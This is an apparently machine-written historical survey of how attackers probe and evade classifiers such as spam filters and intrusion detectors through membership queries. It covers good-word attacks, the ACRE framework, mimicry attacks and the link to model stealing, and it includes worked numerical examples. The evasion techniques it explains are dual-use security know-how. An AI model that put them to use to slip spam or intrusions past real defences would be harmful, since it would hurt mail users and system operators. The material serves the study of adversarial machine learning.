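# Reverse engineering classifiers by query in order to evade them, 2004 to 2016, and its influence on model stealing

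## Classifiers, membership queries and evasion

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many security systems use classifiers with two classes. A spam filter, fraud detector or intrusion detector, for example, flags some inputs as malicious and lets the others through. An attacker can alter a flagged input until it passes, which researchers call evasion. The attacker usually does not know the classifier's rule, but can often send it test inputs and see which ones it blocks. From 2004 on, researchers in machine learning and computer security worked out what an attacker can achieve with that access alone. Most of their early examples came from spam filtering. Some of their methods were later used in attacks that copy commercial prediction models.

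In this report, a positive instance is an input that the classifier flags, and a negative instance is one that it lets through, which is usually the result a spammer wants.

### From a message to a score

In the 1990s several commercial products let users write their own rules for catching junk mail. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues instead trained a filter on mail people had already sorted (*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, 1998). They turned each message into a list with one position for every word in the collection, set to 1 if the message contained the word and 0 if it did not. The list does not record word order or repetition. Each position is a feature, and n stands for the number of features. They also added about 35 phrases, such as "only $", and about 20 features of other kinds, such as the type of domain the sender wrote from (junk almost never came from .edu addresses).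 They then kept the 500 features that carried the most information about whether a message was junk.

Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier. Training it is mostly counting: how often does each word occur in spam, and how often in legitimate mail? The "naive" part is an assumption that, within each class, the presence of one word has no bearing on the presence of any other. That is plainly false for a pair like "free" and "money", but it allows the filter to multiply the separate probabilities together. For a message x with features x₁, …, xₙ, Bayes's theorem then gives the odds that it is spam:

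P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × ∏ᵢ [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + ∑ᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

For this reason, as Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, point out, a set of weights and a threshold are enough to represent a naive Bayes filter. The step from the sum to the weights is short. Let pᵢ be the share of spam messages that contain word i, and qᵢ the share of legitimate messages that do. If the word is present, its term in the sum is log(pᵢ/qᵢ). If it is absent, the term is log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ)). The difference between those two numbers is how far the score moves when someone adds the word, and that difference is the word's weight:

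wᵢ = log [ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ]

The remaining terms (the overall proportion of spam, and what each word would contribute if it were absent) are the same for every message, so they can be included in the threshold T. The filter flags a message when ∑ᵢ wᵢxᵢ > T, which makes it a linear classifier. A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail.

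The filter's operator chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. Sahami and colleagues flagged a message only if its probability of being junk was at least 99.9%, because losing a real message is worse for a user than reading an advertisement. That threshold is about 6.9 in natural log-odds. They did not think naive Bayes gave accurate probabilities, because its independence assumption is false, but they inspected the results and found the cut-off reasonable.

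A maximum entropy filter, the other kind that Lowd and Meek studied, also consists of weights and a threshold. With yes/no features and two classes, it is logistic regression, in which the log-odds are defined as a weighted sum. Naive Bayes training models the messages themselves and derives each weight from the counts for one word. Maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights jointly, without modeling the messages, to make the known labels as probable as possible given the words. If "cheap" and "pills" always appeared together, naive Bayes would count the same evidence twice, whereas joint training could divide one word's worth of weight between them. The two methods can therefore give the same word quite different weights, which matters to an attacker looking for the most useful words to add.

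A small example with invented numbers shows the weakness. "Pills" occurs in 12% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, so its weight is log(0.12 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.88)), or about 2.6. "Meeting" occurs in 2% of spam and 6% of legitimate mail, so its weight is about −1.1. "Cheap" has a weight of 1.2, "order" 0.7, "now" 0.1 and "regards" −0.9, and T is 3.0.

| Message | Sum of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
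| cheap pills order now | 1.2 + 2.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 4.6 | flagged |
| cheap pills order now meeting | 4.6 − 1.1 = 3.5 | flagged |
| cheap pills order now meeting regards | 3.5 − 0.9 = 2.6 | let through |
| cheap order now | 4.6 − 2.6 = 2.0 | let through |

Adding two harmless words gets the advertisement past the filter with its sales pitch intact. Deleting "pills" takes only one change, but then the message no longer mentions the product. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) expresses this difference as an adversarial cost, which measures how much worse the altered message serves its sender.

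Ordinary accuracy tests do not measure this weakness. With its full set of features, Sahami and colleagues' filter caught 98.3% of the junk in a test set of 251 messages and flagged no legitimate mail, but the senders had not written that junk with this filter in mind.

### Membership queries

The spammer in the example needs to find out that "meeting" and "regards" help, but nobody publishes the weights. One way to find out is a membership query, in which the attacker submits a single input of their choosing and learns only which of the two classes it falls in.

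Querying an email filter takes very little equipment. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) describe a spammer who opens a dummy account on a public mail system, where it has the same filter as everyone else's, and sends test messages to it. A test message is a negative instance if it reaches the inbox and a positive one if the filter blocks it.

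The answer does not include the score. In the table above, the messages scoring 4.6 and 3.5 are both blocked, so a spammer who adds "meeting" to the original text cannot tell whether the word helped. The spammer can learn more from a better starting point. Once "meeting" is in the message, adding "regards" gets it through, which shows that "regards" has a negative weight. Much of the later work on algorithms is about choosing each query so that a single yes or no reveals something about the classifier.

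Queries also cost money and attract attention. Lowd and Meek consider it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to find a word list that then gets 10 million messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Theorists usually apply a coarser standard. They call an attack efficient if the number of queries is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n², and infeasible in general if the number doubles with every added feature.

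The theory assumes that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them. A real spammer has to send an actual email, may not know that the filter uses the hour of arrival, and may have no .edu address to write from. Lowd and Meek call their assumption an idealization, and Nelson and colleagues keep it because they want to know what the worst possible adversary could do. Because of this assumption, a proof of efficient evasion applies to feature lists, and extending it to real messages takes further work.

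### Three ideas from learning theory

Membership queries were about twenty years old when spam researchers took them up. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set out to define learning precisely enough to prove which kinds of rule a machine can learn. The learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution. In polynomial time it must produce a rule that, with probability at least 1 − δ, errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs from that same distribution, where δ and ε are small. This standard is usually called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Valiant's learner could also make membership queries by calling a routine named ORACLE, which reported whether a given input was an example of the concept. He saw that if a cipher is secure against an opponent who chooses the texts to encrypt, no efficient learner can reconstruct its encoding function from chosen inputs,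 however simple that function is to compute.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several types of query that a learner can make. A membership query returns, in Angluin's words, "one bit of information". In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and receives either a yes or a counterexample. A spammer cannot make equivalence queries, because no mail provider will confirm a guess at its filter. When only queries are available, Angluin requires the learner to identify the hidden rule exactly, and she shows that this can take a very large number of queries. If the rule accepts a single string of n bits and rejects all others, each "no" eliminates just one candidate, and the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, which is more than a million for n = 20.

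Active learning is the broader practice of letting a learning program influence which examples it trains on. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, give the simplest case in which this helps. A boundary between two classes lies somewhere between 0 and 1. A learner needs on the order of a thousand or more random examples to locate it within a thousandth. A learner that picks its own points needs only about ten queries, because it can query the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeat. Nearly all the evasion algorithms use this kind of binary search between a message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through.

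Practitioners wanted active learning because human labels are expensive, but people cannot always label the queries a learner invents. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes an experiment by Baum and Lang in which people had to label handwritten characters that the learner had synthesised, and many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. An attacker who queries a spam filter does not have this problem, because the filter returns an answer even for a list of unrelated words.

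### Evading, learning and copying

An attacker with query access might want to evade the classifier, learn its boundary, or copy it. Evasion requires one negative instance, a message that the classifier passes and that still does most of what the sender wanted. Learning the boundary requires a description of the whole division between flagged and passed inputs, which for a linear classifier means the relative sizes of all n weights and the threshold. Copying requires a second model that gives the same answers as the first on the inputs its user cares about.

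In the example, the evader can stop after discovering that "meeting" and "regards" together are enough to get past the filter, and doesn't need the weight of "invoice". Someone learning the boundary needs that weight too, along with the weight of every rare word that might change a decision. Someone making a copy can be wrong about rare words, provided the copy agrees with the original on the mail people receive. But such a copy may judge doctored spam poorly, because doctored spam looks like neither ordinary spam nor ordinary correspondence, so a good copy does not guarantee successful evasion.

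Lowd and Meek distinguish their problem from PAC and active learning because their attacker does not try to learn the entire decision surface, they assume no distribution over the inputs, and they measure success by the attacker's own cost. Nelson and colleagues explain the difference using the set of classifiers still consistent with the answers received so far. A learner keeps querying until those classifiers largely agree, whereas an evader can stop once a single low-cost message would get past all of them, even if they disagree about almost everything else.

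An attacker who knows the boundary can evade the classifier, because the weights are enough to calculate the smallest change needed without sending another query. It is much less clear whether the attacker needs to know the boundary. Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features estimates the weights first and then picks the change, while Nelson and colleagues search for the evading message directly.

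Model copying also has origins outside evasion. Settles describes how Craven and Shavlik queried a trained neural network in 1996 to obtain a decision tree that people could read, and how Buciluă and colleagues compressed large models into smaller ones in 2006. He treats both as active learning with a model in place of the annotator. Both methods were meant to produce a more convenient version of a model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) turned copying into an attack on companies that charge for each prediction. They list evasion as one motive, along with avoiding the fees and extracting private training data. They note that when a service returns only a class label, the attacker is in the membership-query setting of learning theory, and they extend an algorithm by Lowd and Meek for that case.

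This history is about how much of a classifier's boundary an attacker has to learn to evade it, and how methods for evading and learning classifiers became methods for copying them.

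## Guessing what a spam filter dislikes, before 2005

By 2003 spammers were writing messages to get past naive Bayes filters. Paul Graham, a programmer who had promoted these filters, pointed out in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that there are only two ways to do this: add words that the filter associates with legitimate mail, or use fewer words that it associates with spam. He was not worried yet. His own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam, and in December 2002 he had said that he saw no way for a spammer to find out the best words to add (quoted in Graham-Cumming, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, 2006). Those words are the names of a user's friends and the terms the user needs at work, which differ for every recipient.

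### Random words and feedback

John Graham-Cumming had written POPFile, an open-source naive Bayes program that sorts its user's mail. At the MIT Spam Conference on 16 January 2004, he presented two attacks on it. In the first, which he calls passive, he added random words to a short spam message without knowing whether they would help. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

His second attack was active, meaning that the spammer finds out what happened to each message. Graham-Cumming again added random words, but also a web bug. As Peters (2004) explains in *spam classification breaker*, a thread on a Python mailing list, a web bug is a link to an image on the spammer's server, and the link includes the recipient's email address. If the recipient's mail program displays the message, it fetches the image, and the spammer knows that the message reached a reader. Each time one did,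 Graham-Cumming used its added words to train a second Bayesian filter. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered. "Berkshire" and "Marriott" were apparently among them. Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott.

So a spammer could discover personal words after all. In a 2023 blog post, Graham-Cumming described the core of the talk as using one filter to learn the characteristics of another, identical one. The attacker's filter was an early surrogate, a model trained to stand in for the target. Each test message was also a rough membership query. If the image request arrived, the message had passed, but if not, the filter might have blocked the message or the user might not have opened it.

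Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical. It took 10,000 messages to learn one person's vocabulary, and that person could stop it by turning off remote images. Microsoft soon turned them off by default in Outlook Express for messages from unknown senders. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed the change after reading Graham-Cumming's slides.

A reader of the mailing list suggested an easier way to guess, which was to collect words from a target's public web pages and posts. Graham-Cumming replied in *spam classification breaker* (2004) that he had already tried this on himself. It worked less well than the web bugs but was practical, since around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address online were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail). Peters had occasionally seen spammers go further and send an advertisement as a reply to a target's post, with the whole post included.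 He expected such a message to pass the filter but annoy its reader too much to sell anything. Lowd and Meek later expressed this trade-off as adversarial cost.

### Common words

Gregory Wittel and Felix Wu, of the University of California, Davis, asked in 2004 how far a spammer could get without any feedback. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, sort the existing tricks into four main classes:

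- Tokenization attacks break up the words that a filter looks for, for example by putting spaces between the letters.
- Obfuscation hides the content through encodings or substituted letters.
- Weak statistical attacks add purely random material.
- Strong statistical attacks add material that the spammer has some reason to think will help, as in Graham-Cumming's second attack.

Most spammers relied on the simpler tricks. Graham-Cumming (2004) reported in *Novelty, Trends and Questions* that about 80% of spam contained some trickery or obfuscation, based on 28 million messages that the security company Sophos had collected over ten months. Wittel and Wu thought these tricks often backfired, because the odd spellings and codes they leave behind rarely occur in legitimate mail.

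In their own test, they added words that are common in everyone's English, rather than learning one user's vocabulary. They added between 10 and 400 words to a very short spam message that advertised a spyware remover and contained a single link. For each length, they made 1,000 versions with random dictionary words and 1,000 with words from a list of common English words, from which they had removed the ones typical of spam. They sent all of these to two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they had trained from a pool of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages.

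CRM114 caught every version. The common words even tended to raise the spam score it assigned, perhaps because some of the resulting word sequences resembled spam. SpamBayes did much worse. It has a third category, "unsure", for messages with middling scores, and the table shows how many of each 1,000 versions fell into each category.

| Words added | Dictionary words: flagged / unsure / passed | Common words: flagged / unsure / passed |
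|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Wittel and Wu concluded that using common words cut the number of added words needed to about a quarter. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, as 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words still passed. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, but with that many, nearly all the messages were still classified as "unsure" and none had passed as legitimate.

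It is hard to generalize from this experiment because it used only one advertisement and the two filters gave opposite results. Even the random words did far better against SpamBayes than against POPFile. Wittel and Wu suggest that differences in training mail or scoring may explain this. Graham-Cumming also reports the criticism that the test messages had very little header information (the sender, route and other details that accompany an email). Most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, so SpamBayes had less evidence than it would have had in normal use.

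### A game with complete information

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the first systematic treatment, instead gives the attacker all the information. It describes spam filtering as a game between a naive Bayes filter and an attacker who is penalized for every change to a message and gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through. The filter's operator gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, most of all from blocking legitimate mail.

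Suppose the filter flags a message x. Its score exceeds the threshold by some amount, which Dalvi and colleagues call the gap. Changing feature i from xᵢ to x′ᵢ costs the attacker Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) and lowers the score by a known gain gᵢ. The attacker's best reply is the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

minimize ∑ᵢ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) subject to ∑ᵢ gᵢ ≥ gap(x)

The invented message from the previous section, "cheap pills order now", scores 4.6, which is 1.6 above the threshold of 3.0. Suppose adding a word costs 1 and deleting one costs 5. Adding "meeting" and "regards" lowers the score by 2.0 at a total cost of 2, while deleting "pills" would cost 5. The spammer adds both words if delivery is worth more than 2, and otherwise leaves the message alone.

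With thousands of words and unequal costs, finding the best combination is harder. It is a form of the knapsack problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues make it manageable by rounding the gains to whole steps. Let C(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w steps using only the first i features. For each possible value of feature i, the attacker adds the cost of changing to that value to the already computed cost of covering the remaining steps with the first i − 1 features. C(i, w) is the smallest of these sums. The running time grows with the product of the gap in steps and the total number of values the features can take. If every added word has the same cost, the attacker can skip this calculation and add the words with the most negative weights first.

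The filter can then prepare for this attacker. An ordinary naive Bayes filter estimates how often spammers write a message x′. The adjusted filter also counts every spam message that the attacker would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = ∑ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the attacker would send as x′

If x′ is "cheap pills order now meeting regards", the sum includes the plain advertisement. In the invented figures, only 2% of spam contains "meeting", so spam without the word is 49 times as common as spam with it, and counting the plain advertisement raises the estimate sharply. The filter can now classify as spam a message that it would otherwise have narrowly accepted.

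The filter cannot check every possible original, but it can assume that the attacker altered the message as little as possible. Every change was then necessary, so undoing any one of them must push the message back over the threshold. The filter finds the features whose reversal would do this, reverses them one at a time, and adds up the probabilities of the resulting messages. The sum is a lower bound on the contribution from disguised messages, and in the experiments it was accurate enough to classify well.

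Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two email collections. One of them, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. Once the attacker could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481, while the adjusted filter missed 93. Limiting the attacker to 200 added characters gave almost the same result (477 and 94). When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one 164. The adjusted filter also blocked slightly less legitimate mail than the ordinary one.

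These results depend on the attacker doing exactly what the filter expects. The simulated spammer assumed an ordinary naive Bayes filter and stopped changing a message as soon as it would pass. A spammer who added a few more good words than needed would defeat the check, because undoing one change would no longer bring the message back over the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues leave the spammer's best response to an adjusted filter for future work.

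They ran a simplified version of the game over several rounds. After each round, the attacker trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and planned the next attack against that model, which performed about as well as the filter. The filter's results alternated between two levels. Good words that the attacker had used became common in spam and stopped helping it get through. The attacker dropped them, and a round later the filter again treated them as signs of legitimate mail.

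In their main analysis, Dalvi and colleagues assume that both sides know every relevant parameter, including the filter's chosen features and the probability it assigns to each word, so the attacker has no need to learn anything. They thought this unlikely in practice but expected each side to be able to make a rough guess, and they listed incomplete information among the open problems. They thank Daniel Lowd, among others, for comments on a draft. The following year, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and replaced it with membership queries.

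### Intrusion detectors and watermarks

Researchers in computer security had already studied evasion by an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) examined detectors that monitor a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. These detectors typically record the short sequences of calls that occur in normal use, often six at a time, and treat unfamiliar sequences as signs of a break-in. In a mimicry attack, the intruder arranges the harmful calls so that every sequence looks normal, often by adding calls that have no useful effect, such as opening and closing a file. Wagner and Soto adapted an existing attack script in this way so that a detector called pH did not notice it. Tan and colleagues published related attacks in the same year. The intruder can plan such an attack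 without testing anything on the target, because the detector's method is public and machines with the same software have similar records of normal behavior, whereas a spam filter trained on one person's mail is harder to simulate.

Attacks on digital watermarks were closer to the later query attacks on classifiers. A watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher hides in an image or recording, for example to identify illegal copies. In the late 1990s Cox and Linnartz, among others, studied attackers who have a working detector, such as a media player that refuses unauthorized files. The attacker changes a marked file slightly, checks whether the detector still finds the mark, and repeats until it doesn't, while trying to preserve the picture or sound. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) shows that this is the same optimization problem as evading a classifier, since both attackers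 look for the smallest change that moves an input across a boundary. Watermark researchers also studied an attack that recovers the hidden pattern, much like learning a classifier's boundary rather than just evading it. It takes many queries, but the attacker can then remove the mark cleanly or forge it on other files. Neither Wittel and Wu nor Dalvi and colleagues cite any work on watermarks, and Quiring and colleagues found that in 2017 researchers in the two fields were still developing similar attacks and defenses without noticing each other's work.

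## The reverse-engineering problem posed in 2005

In *Research*, an overview on his website, Lowd traces his work on evasion to the summer of 2004, which he spent at Microsoft Research with Christopher Meek, studying the "good words" that spammers add to their mail. A year later they presented *Adversarial Learning* at a data-mining conference in Chicago. Later researchers built mainly on its definition of the attacker's task, which Lowd and Meek named adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), and less on its algorithms and experiments. The two admitted that solving spammers' problems might look counterproductive, but thought that learning the weaknesses of current classifiers was the only way to fix them.

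### What the attacker starts with

Every input x is a list of n feature values, which may be yes/no answers, whole numbers or real numbers. The classifier c assigns it 1 if it flags the input and 0 if it lets it through. The attacker has:

- knowledge of the features, and the ability to submit any combination of values as a membership query, as often as necessary
- one positive instance, x⁺, and one negative instance, x⁻
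- a cost function a(x), which gives every possible input a number that is zero or higher (the lower the number, the better the input serves the attacker).

The attacker also knows the type of classifier, for example that it is linear, but not its weights, threshold, training data or the score behind any answer. Lowd and Meek did not expect the two starting instances to be hard to find in most domains. A spammer can use any blocked advertisement as x⁺ and any delivered message as x⁻.

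The ideal instance, xᴬ, is what the attacker would send if there were no classifier. In spam, it is the most persuasive version of the advertisement. It can differ from x⁺, although Nelson and colleagues later used one message for both. They noted that this makes the attacker less covert, because the queries stay close to what the attacker wants to send.

### Costs

A linear cost function adds up the changes from the ideal instance, each multiplied by its own price:

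a(x) = ∑ᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|, with every aᵢ greater than 0

If the features record which words are present, |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ| is 1 when the spammer has added or removed word i and 0 otherwise, so the cost is the sum of the weights aᵢ of the changed words. Lowd and Meek expected the product's name to have a higher weight than most other words. A uniform linear cost function sets every aᵢ to 1, so it counts the changes. This suits a spammer who wants to add or disguise as few words as possible.

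The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier lets through:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x with c(x) = 0

An input that passes at exactly this cost is an instance of minimal adversarial cost (IMAC). As finding one may take too many queries, Lowd and Meek also define a looser target, which allows the cost to be up to k times the minimum:

IMAC(c, a) = {x : c(x) = 0 and a(x) = MAC(c, a)}

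k-IMAC(c, a) = {x : c(x) = 0 and a(x) ≤ k · MAC(c, a)}

In the invented example from the earlier sections, the ideal message is "cheap pills order now", which the filter blocks. The table gives the costs of two messages that pass, first under a uniform cost and then under a linear cost in which adding a word costs 1 and deleting one costs 5.

| Message | Uniform cost | Linear cost |
|---|---|---|
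| cheap order now | 1 | 5 |
| cheap pills order now meeting regards | 2 | 2 |
| MAC | 1 | 2 |

With the uniform cost, the best message is "cheap order now", which no longer mentions the product, and the longer message is a 2-IMAC. With the linear cost, the longer message is the best, and "cheap order now" is not even a 2-IMAC because deleting "pills" costs 2.5 times the minimum. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that uniform costs are less expressive, but use them because they make some problems tractable. Even the general linear form is limited, since it assigns the same cost to deleting "cheap" whether or not "pills" is still in the message.

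### Learnable with a reasonable number of queries

A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a family of cost functions if a single algorithm can find an IMAC for every classifier and every cost function in those families, using a number of membership queries that is polynomial in three quantities:

- n, the number of features
- size(c), the length of the classifier's description
- size(x⁺, x⁻), the length of the two starting instances.

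The family is ACRE k-learnable if the algorithm always finds a k-IMAC, for some constant k.

The lengths are there because weights and feature values can have many digits. Binary search needs about 33 yes/no answers to find a ten-digit number, and three or four more for each further digit. An attacker facing a filter with very long weights may therefore need many queries even if n is small. (Nelson and colleagues later dropped these lengths from the definition, partly because some classifiers have no obvious description length.)

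It matters that one algorithm has to work for the whole family of classifiers. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues pointed out in *Classifier Evasion* (2010) that if the family had only one member, the attacker would already know the classifier and could find the best input without any queries.

The number of queries needed also depends on the cost function. If every input costs the same, the attacker needs no queries, because x⁻ is already as good as any other input that passes. An attacker who can learn the classifier exactly with few queries can then calculate the lowest-cost input that passes under any well-behaved cost function. The definition places no limit on how long this calculation takes, whereas Valiant's learner had to finish in polynomial time.

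### How this differs from learning the classifier

When the boundary is hard to learn, the most important of the three differences from PAC and active learning mentioned earlier is that the attacker can leave part of it unlearned. Lowd and Meek show that, for linear classifiers with yes/no features, it can be intractable to determine whether a given feature matters at all. Their attacker can still find an input that evades the classifier at no more than twice the minimum cost, provided that changing each feature costs the same.

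A filter that lets through only one of the 2ⁿ possible messages illustrates why it matters that the inputs follow no assumed distribution. Angluin shows that a PAC learner can handle such a rule with a number of random examples that grows only linearly with n. The one acceptable message will probably appear among the examples if it is common, and if it is too rare to appear, the learner can leave it out and still be right almost all the time. A spammer who concluded from such a sample that the filter blocks everything would have a nearly perfect model of the filter but still could not get an advertisement through.

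Later work did not always distinguish these two goals. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, define reverse engineering as finding a rule that rarely disagrees with the target on inputs from a given distribution. They prove that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can learn it efficiently too, and they describe this as a significant generalization of the ACRE results. Their result does cover far more kinds of classifier, but it guarantees only a good copy on typical inputs, not an IMAC.

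Measuring success by cost means that the same filter can pose different problems to two attackers, even though a PAC learner's error rate would be the same for both. A spammer selling watches can drop the word "pills" without losing any of the message's value, while one selling pills would lose most of it.

### Boolean formulas

Lowd and Meek first apply the definition to classifiers with yes/no features that flag an input when a logical formula is true. The full family of such formulas is not ACRE learnable under most cost functions of interest. Their counterexample is a formula that lets through exactly two inputs, x′ and x″. It is short, because it only has to spell out two lists of n values. Suppose x′ is the cheaper of the two and the attacker starts with x″. As with the single string in Angluin's example, each failed query rules out just one candidate, so the attacker has to guess or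 try an exponential number of inputs. (With only one acceptable input there would be no difficulty, because the attacker would start with it.)

Accepting a k-IMAC does not help in general. With 50 features and uniform costs, if x″ differs from the ideal instance in all 50 features and x′ differs in 24, then x″ costs more than twice as much as x′, so x′ is the only 2-IMAC. Even an attacker who knew that x′ was exactly 24 changes away would have more than 120 trillion candidates.

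Lowd and Meek hoped that further research would lead to classifiers that are provably hard to reverse engineer. The classifier in the counterexample comes close, but it would be useless as a spam filter because it would block all legitimate mail except two messages. The counterexample shows that no efficient attack works on every possible formula, but it does not show that any practical filter is safe.

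Simpler formulas are easy to learn. A conjunction flags an input only if all its conditions hold. Lowd and Meek's example is X₂ ∧ ¬X₄ ∧ X₅, which means that features 2 and 5 are present and feature 4 is absent. If there are five features, standing for the words "hello", "pills", "now", "regards" and "order", the filter blocks messages that contain "pills" and "order" but not "regards". The attacker starts from a blocked message, "hello pills order", and changes one feature at a time, restoring it before changing the next.

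| Feature changed | Test message | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | pills order | flagged | X₁ is irrelevant |
| X₂ | hello order | let through | "pills" must be present |
| X₃ | hello pills now order | flagged | X₃ is irrelevant |
| X₄ | hello pills regards order | let through | "regards" must be absent |
| X₅ | hello pills | let through | "order" must be present |

Five queries reveal the formula, and n queries are enough for any conjunction of n features. If the filter blocks the ideal message, the spammer can get it through by breaking any one of the three conditions, so the MAC is the smallest of a₂, a₄ and a₅. A spammer who would rather add a word than delete one would add "regards".

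The method depends on having x⁺. A conjunction that mentions every feature is true of only one input, so finding it without x⁺ may take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, as with Angluin's single string. With five features, that means 31 queries instead of five, and with 50 features, about a quadrillion instead of 50.

A disjunction flags an input if at least one condition holds, as a filter with a list of banned words does. The attacker can learn it in the same way from x⁻, a delivered message, by adding each word in turn and noting which ones get the message blocked.

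Lowd and Meek also consider filters that block a message if it contains every word in at least one of several groups of k words, a rule called a monotone k-DNF formula. The attacker can test each possible group by submitting a message that contains only those words. With a vocabulary of n words, this takes on the order of nᵏ queries, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k, so the family counts as ACRE learnable. Testing every pair from 1,000 words takes 499,500 queries. For the 23,000 dictionary words that Lowd and Meek used in their spam tests, it takes more than 264 million, far above the 100,000 they considered reasonable for a large campaign.

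The same reasoning applies to any family of formulas that an attacker can learn exactly with polynomially many membership queries. Once the attacker knows the formula, a computer can check all 2ⁿ possible inputs and choose the one with the lowest cost among those that the formula lets through. This search is finite because the features are yes/no rather than real-valued, but it may be very slow. If the filter bans pairs of words, for example, deleting the fewest words so that no banned pair remains is the vertex cover problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. ACRE learnability therefore limits the number of queries the attacker needs, but the attack may still take too much computation to be practical.

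### What the definition leaves out

Assuming that the attacker can query any list of feature values and knows the cost of each list is an idealization. Lowd and Meek did not address how an attacker learns about the features, because the answer often depends on the domain. In their spam tests, they let the attacker use mainly words that would be easy to guess.

In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues describe two ways the match between real objects and feature lists can fail. First, several emails can have the same list. A filter that ignores word order would treat a fluent advertisement and a jumble of the same words identically, although only the advertisement would sell anything. The spammer's cost therefore depends on more than the features. Second, some lists do not correspond to any email. If a filter has one feature for the word "order" and another for the phrase "order now",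 no message can contain the phrase without the word. Some features then cannot be changed one at a time, as they were in the conjunction example.

The definition also assumes a classifier that never changes and always gives the same answer to the same query. Lowd and Meek asked when ACRE learning could still work against a noisy classifier, and whether what an attacker learns about a spam filter would still be useful after the filter is retrained. Both questions were still open in 2010. If a filter lets the same message through only some of the time, it is unclear what the MAC is, so Nelson and colleagues proposed a new definition that accounts for the probability of getting through. They also noted that if the operator retrains the filter on the attacker's queries and labels them all as malicious, the filter may become harder to evade but may also start to block legitimate mail that resembles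 them.

Lowd and Meek also asked what an attacker could learn by observation alone, when any test query would be impractical, and when an attacker could infer features that were not known in advance. They partly answered the first question that same year in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compiling lists of useful words from public collections of text without querying the filter.

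They also wondered about systems other than ordinary classifiers, such as collective classification, in which a program labels related items together. Lowd later worked on a method for training such models to withstand an adversary who manipulates some of the features.

The other was regression, in which the output is a number. Their example was an attacker who wants to work out how an insurer sets car insurance rates. Numerical answers reveal much more than a yes or no. As Nelson and colleagues noted, n + 1 queries are enough to recover a linear function of n features exactly, one for each weight and one for the constant. If an insurer calculated premiums as a linear function of 20 features, an attacker could work out the formula from 21 well-chosen quotes.

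## Algorithms for linear classifiers

Many spam filters in 2005 were linear classifiers. Lowd and Meek devised two algorithms for evading such classifiers, one for continuous features, which can take any numerical value, and one for yes/no features. In both, the attacker starts with a flagged input x⁺ and an accepted input x⁻.

Both rely on the gap of an input, which is the distance from its score to the threshold:

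gap(x) = |∑ᵢ wᵢxᵢ − T|

Dalvi and colleagues measured the gap only for flagged messages, but here it applies to both classes. The attacker cannot see it.

### Finding a feature that matters

The attacker first needs evidence about at least one weight. A sign witness for feature f is a pair of inputs, one flagged (s⁺) and one accepted (s⁻), that differ only in f. Since s⁺ scores above T and s⁻ does not, subtracting one score from the other gives

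w_f · (s⁺_f − s⁻_f) > 0

because all the other features cancel out. If the flagged input has the higher value of f, the weight is positive. Otherwise it is negative.

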